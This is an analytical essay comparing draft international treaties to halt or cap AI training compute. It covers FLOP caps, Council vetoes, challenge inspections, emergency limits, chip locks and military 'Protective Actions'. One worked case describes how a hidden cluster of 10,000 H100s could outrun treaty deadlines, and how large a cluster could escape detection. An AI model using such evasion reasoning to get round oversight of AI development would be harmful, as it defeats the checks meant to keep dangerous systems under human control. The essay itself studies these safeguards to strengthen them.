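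A cap of 10^27 FLOP is twice the estimated compute of Grok 4. Licensed developers could keep training models of Grok 4's size and would reach the cap only with the next generation. At fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would grow from Grok 4's level to the cap in about five months. Such a cap is easier for companies and governments to accept, and it makes sense if models of roughly today's size are tolerable under supervision. MIRI mostly agrees that today's models are tolerable, but it thinks nobody would recognise the last safe model in time to stop there. A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves little or no room for that error.

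The speed limits make *A Narrow Path* stricter than its cap alone would. A site at the permitted maximum, working at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year and need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, a site could reach that total in about 290 days. A speed limit is also easier to check than a cap, because inspectors can count chips without reconstructing what the chips computed. But it becomes outdated just as a cap does.

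Earlier proposals set much lower limits. Scholefield and colleagues report that in 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a threshold of 10^21 FLOP. A treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Bilge later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, whose trigger is 10,000 times Miotti's earlier threshold and whose cap is a million times as high. Better training methods would have been a reason to lower the limits, so the increase probably reflects a new judgement about which models are dangerous or what governments might sign.

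Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in March 2025. Above a compute threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would audit a developer's models, security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The decision to pause would depend on tests that can't show a model is safe, as the UK's institute has said of its own evaluations.

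The treaty would therefore need a rule for inconclusive tests. Righetti, a researcher cited in the review, wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to prove that the model is safe. If the tests are inconclusive, development continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

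### Who can change the numbers

In MIRI's draft, the treaty is governed by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Every positive decision needs the consent of both. The Council appoints and can recall a Director-General, who heads a technical body that proposes changes to the limits. Either member can veto these changes. Amendments to the treaty take effect as soon as the Council agrees, and the other parties may only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers small so that the rules can change quickly, and they expect the Council to admit other powerful states later.

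Two governments that agree could lower the cap in a day, faster than any of the environmental or shipping treaties allows. But countries such as India or France would have to obey limits they had no vote on. Partly to avoid this problem, the Montreal Protocol requires votes on its limits to win a separate majority among developing countries.

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can also act alone to immediately change the FLOP limits, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters, or the boundaries of prohibited research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can refuse.

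Suppose someone discovers a training method that is ten times as efficient, and the Director-General lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If China or the United States withholds its approval, the cap returns to 10^24 after thirty days, although a run of that size can now achieve what used to take 10^25. The draft partly guards against this by limiting declared runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can leave the new method off it. The list doesn't cover smaller runs. If the emergency change had reduced the largest permitted unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to 8, its lapse would again let clusters of 9 to 16 chips use the new method without monitoring.

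The text leaves open whether the Director-General may issue the same emergency change again on day 31. If so, the Director-General alone could keep a limit in force indefinitely against a Council member's wishes. If not, a member can end any emergency limit by taking no action.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that also argues for a halt. It sets up a fifteen-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. No member has a veto. If the members can't reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides whether it continues. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to keep a lower cap in force over the objections of both the United States and China. This solves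 the problem of the lapsing limit, but it makes both countries less likely to sign.

The two versions also differ on permission for ordinary runs. In the book's version, an application for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP succeeds if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though the agency can extend that deadline. MIRI's version requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000 by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of rental prices, so the two governments would need inspectors all over the world to approve some very small projects. Either government could also hold back the other's companies by refusing approval.

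### From a question to an attack

MIRI's draft gives a party that suspects a breach two routes. Under Article XI, the party notifies the suspect, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't satisfactory, that party can take the matter to the Council. The Council can order closer monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

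Under Article X, a party can request a challenge inspection, apparently without waiting for the five days to pass. If the Council agrees, the suspect has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the suspect must approve the inspectors, so the parties would need to agree on a list of inspectors before any dispute began. No country has to accept more than twenty inspections a year. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and many more below that size. Inspectors could use twenty visits to follow up strong suspicions in a large country, but not to replace regular monitoring.

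Article XII allows a single state to take Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The state may act against a party or an outsider if it has credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty's main articles. Article II makes that condition easier to meet, because it presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. On paper, this presumption covers a developer that miscounts and trains a model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

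The article restricts the use of force. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians and may not seize territory or try to change the government. The attacker must also publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Force is a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" are exempt from the requirement to try other measures first, and almost any large training run is time-sensitive. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

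Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against such a threat whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that clear conditions deter cheating and make abuse harder. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Their legal basis is weaker, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and lawyers have long disputed how far it covers attacks that haven't begun. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate is much harder to rely on when the target is a nuclear power like China or the United States.

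### The case: 10,000 hidden H100s

Suppose one Council member's satellites show a row of cooling towers beside a small building that the other member hasn't declared. The accuser thinks the building contains 10,000 H100s, but it could instead be a cryptocurrency mine or a military computing centre that does no AI work.

Under the draft, any cluster of more than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility, so an undeclared cluster is a breach whatever its chips are computing. Inspectors would only have to see the chips to establish a breach. The main exception is the treaty's first 120 days, which give the parties time to find and register their clusters.

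If the suspect starts a training run when the question arrives, and the chips work at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the run outpaces the procedure:

| Time since the question | What the draft requires | Compute performed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | Nothing yet | 10^23, the post-training cap |
| 36 hours | Acknowledgement | 5 × 10^23 |
| 3 days | Nothing more | 10^24, the general cap |
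| 5 days | Clarification | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 days | Access, if the Council approves an inspection on day 5 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 29 days | No further deadline | 10^25 |

MIRI's estimate is even shorter, at 1.2 days to the general cap. It assumes that the chips run at 50 per cent of peak speed and use 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit ones. MIRI's figure of 730 days for a cluster of 16 chips rests on the same assumptions. A developer could therefore match that figure without running the chips at full speed, and the scheme has less spare margin for a cluster of that size than a calculation with 16-bit operations suggests.

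The main problem is the suspect's vote rather than the deadlines. If the accuser asked for an inspection at once and the Council agreed within the hour, inspectors could enter after a day, when the run had used about a third of the 10^24 FLOP. This could work well against a third country that both Council members distrust, but here the suspect is on the Council and has to consent to the inspection. Nothing in the draft excludes it from voting on the inspection or on whether it broke the treaty. MIRI took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the Convention's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council members vote to stop it.

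The accuser still has its own intelligence, and the technical body must share everything it learns. The accuser can impose trade restrictions by itself, and it can use force without the Council's approval because the Council reviews Protective Actions only afterwards. So the suspect can veto a visit by inspectors but not an air strike, and the attacker can veto a finding that the strike was unjustified. This is close to the opposite of what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend for companies, because the mild joint measures are the most likely to be unavailable.

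The same site would cause less alarm under the other proposals. In *A Narrow Path*, 10,000 H100s fall just under the speed limit, so the site would be unlicensed but small enough to license, and the run wouldn't reach the 10^25 trigger until day 29. Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap would also give the parties 29 days, enough for the clarification and an inspection. But someone would first have to notice the site, and according to *How to Catch a GPU*, neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues include measures for finding hidden data centres. *A Narrow Path* proposes using satellites, aircraft and electricity data, but it has no challenge inspections to confirm what they find.

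### Halting the run during clarification

MIRI's draft already provides several ways to stop a run. A party that discovers an illegal run on its territory must halt it, and the technical body can pause a declared run that shows worrying abilities. If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a declared facility are doing, the operator must switch them off. None of these provisions covers a site whose owner denies that it contains AI chips. The draft could close this gap by requiring the suspected party to keep the site shut down from when it receives a credible question until it answers or inspectors arrive.

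The direct cost of a false alarm is modest. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, so if they last four years, five idle days waste about $1 million. The operator would lose more if the site served customers, and far more if it ran a hospital system or an air-defence network. A rival could also abuse the rule by requesting halts repeatedly. Twenty halts of five days each would close a site for 100 days a year, so the treaty should limit repeated requests and make an accuser pay for unfounded ones. It could also require two independent kinds of evidence, which would prevent many false alarms.

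A halt reveals little about the suspect's software, which makes it easier to accept than an inspection of logs. The accuser can check a halt at a 10-megawatt site from outside, because satellites can detect the heat that much computing gives off. It probably couldn't do this at a site with 1,000 chips. The accuser reveals more than the suspect does, because it has to name the building, which shows what its satellites or informants can find. Governments would be most reluctant to accept halts at military sites. They might agree to declare such sites in advance and let inspectors monitor them with more automated equipment, as the draft already allows, in return for an exemption from the emergency shutdown.

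### Inspecting unless a majority objects

The obvious fix for the blocked inspection is to let inspections go ahead unless a majority of the Council objects. With only two members, a majority means both, and the accuser would never vote against its own request, so each country would in effect gain a right to inspect the other. In the book's version, which has a fifteen-member council, an inspection needs eight votes in favour, so a suspect with influential friends could avoid one if eight members abstained. Under the reversed rule, eight members would have to vote openly against the inspection to stop it.

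More inspections would follow, including more of innocent sites. The limit of twenty inspections a year limits the harm, but a determined cheat might deliberately raise suspicions about harmless sites so that the accuser uses up its inspections there. It would help a little to let unused inspections carry over to later years, or to not count inspections that find a breach.

Inspectors can check whether a building contains AI chips by walking through it, without reading code or connecting a device. But the location and layout of a military computing centre are also secret, and a government may suspect that the other side wants the visit in order to learn them. The inspectors could come from neutral countries, though the two great powers might trust them less than their own people.

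Political acceptance is the biggest obstacle. The veto is one of the main attractions of MIRI's draft for the United States and China, and they may refuse to join without it. A compromise would keep the veto but add a consequence for using it. If a Council member blocked an inspection of its own territory, the treaty would presume that the site was a breach, and deliveries of new chips to that country would stop until it admitted inspectors. The country could still protect a real secret if it was willing to go without new chips. The presumption should not extend to Protective Actions, or a refusal to open a military base could become a legal excuse to bomb it.

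### Keeping an emergency limit until the parties replace it

With this fix, an emergency limit would stay in force after thirty days until the Council agreed on a new one. A member could no longer restore the old cap by staying silent, much as Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to stop the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran.

A mistaken limit would then be just as hard to remove. Measures of AI progress such as Ho and colleagues' capability scale can give false alarms, so a Director-General who relied on them would sometimes lower the cap for no good reason. A single Council member could then keep the cap low. The country with the weaker AI industry would have a motive to do this, because a lower cap would hold its rival back more.

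Publishing the evidence for a lower limit can be dangerous. If the Director-General announces that a new method has cut training costs tenfold, every laboratory learns that such a method exists, and some will look for it. If the reasons stay secret, governments have to trust an official who is restricting their companies. A small group of experts from both countries could examine the evidence in private and publish only whether they agree, though they could also leak the method.

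The United States and China are unlikely to give one official permanent power over their limits. They might accept a narrower version, in which an emergency change can lower the cap by at most a factor of ten and lasts six months instead of thirty days. Six months is long enough to test whether the new method works as reported. It also gives the technical body time to test models from declared runs, as Article XIII allows, and find out what a given amount of compute can now achieve.

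### Prevention in the chips

The other repairs all depend on a government obeying an order. Chips could instead be built so that they can't run large jobs without permission. MIRI's draft allows for remote switches that the Council could use if it can't verify compliance. Scher and colleagues also describe a stricter system, in which several countries must regularly renew a chip's licence and the chip shuts down if any of them refuses. A simpler measure is to slow the connections between groups of chips.

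None of this would stop the run in this case, because the hidden H100s have no such locks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready within months. They hope engineers could refit existing chips in one to two years, but someone would have to find the chips first, and an owner can refuse a software update. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need only a small fraction of those. The locks would become more useful as older chips without them wore out.

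A false alarm would do more damage with the locks than with the other repairs, because an error in the licensing system could shut down many data centres at once, including those that run ordinary services. Hackers and militaries would try to take control of the switches. The locks compare well on secrecy, since a chip can be kept out of a large run without reporting its other work. But one country's engineers would have to trust hardware that the other country had helped to design.

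A mutual off switch may be the hardest fix to get both countries to accept, because China would have to let the United States disable its AI infrastructure, perhaps at the start of a war, and the United States would have to accept the same risk. Slower connections are probably a better starting point because they don't give either side the power to switch off the other's computers.

### Do steps make sense when the harm is irreversible?

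MIRI argues that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. If that is right, penalties after a breach come too late. MIRI therefore proposes the power to use force early.

The reply is that a cap set well below the danger point leaves time for milder steps. In this case, the suspect has performed 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the time its explanation is due, less than half the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Unless the suspect's methods are much better than everyone else's, the resulting model would be weaker than some already available to download. The other party would have good reason to act, but not to launch missiles immediately.

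How long the steps can take depends on the number of chips. An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so the parties can stop a run in time if

3.4 × 10^19 × chips × days < dangerous level

The count of days runs from the start of training until somebody stops it, including the time before anyone notices. If the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, the accuser needs 30 days to notice the run, and the procedure takes another 5, the steps are fast enough to stop any hidden cluster below about 84,000 H100s before it reaches that threshold. Cutting the procedure from five days to one would raise the limit to only 94,000 H100s, whereas noticing the run in 15 days would raise it to 146,000. Drafters who want to save time should therefore put more effort into detection than into shorter deadlines.

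Better methods reduce this margin quickly. At g = 6, the safe cluster size falls from 84,000 chips to 14,000 after a year and to 2,300 after two. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out a state concealing 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so the steps may already be too slow after the first year. The calculation also assumes that the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, but nobody knows where it begins. The shrinking margin is the strongest practical argument for MIRI's restrictions on research.

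Governments could also gain time by reducing the number of chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the hardware for a dangerous run. They decided against this because they think monitoring can work and because people would lose useful AI services, but their draft lets the Council limit how many chips the world makes each year.

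A state could also leave the treaty openly instead of hiding a cluster. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state has to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. A government that leaves to train a larger model has little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a country switched a million H100s from serving customers to training, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in three days. A low cap would provide no useful delay at that scale. The other parties would have to rely on controls already in the chips, or on having deterred the attempt with the threat of force.
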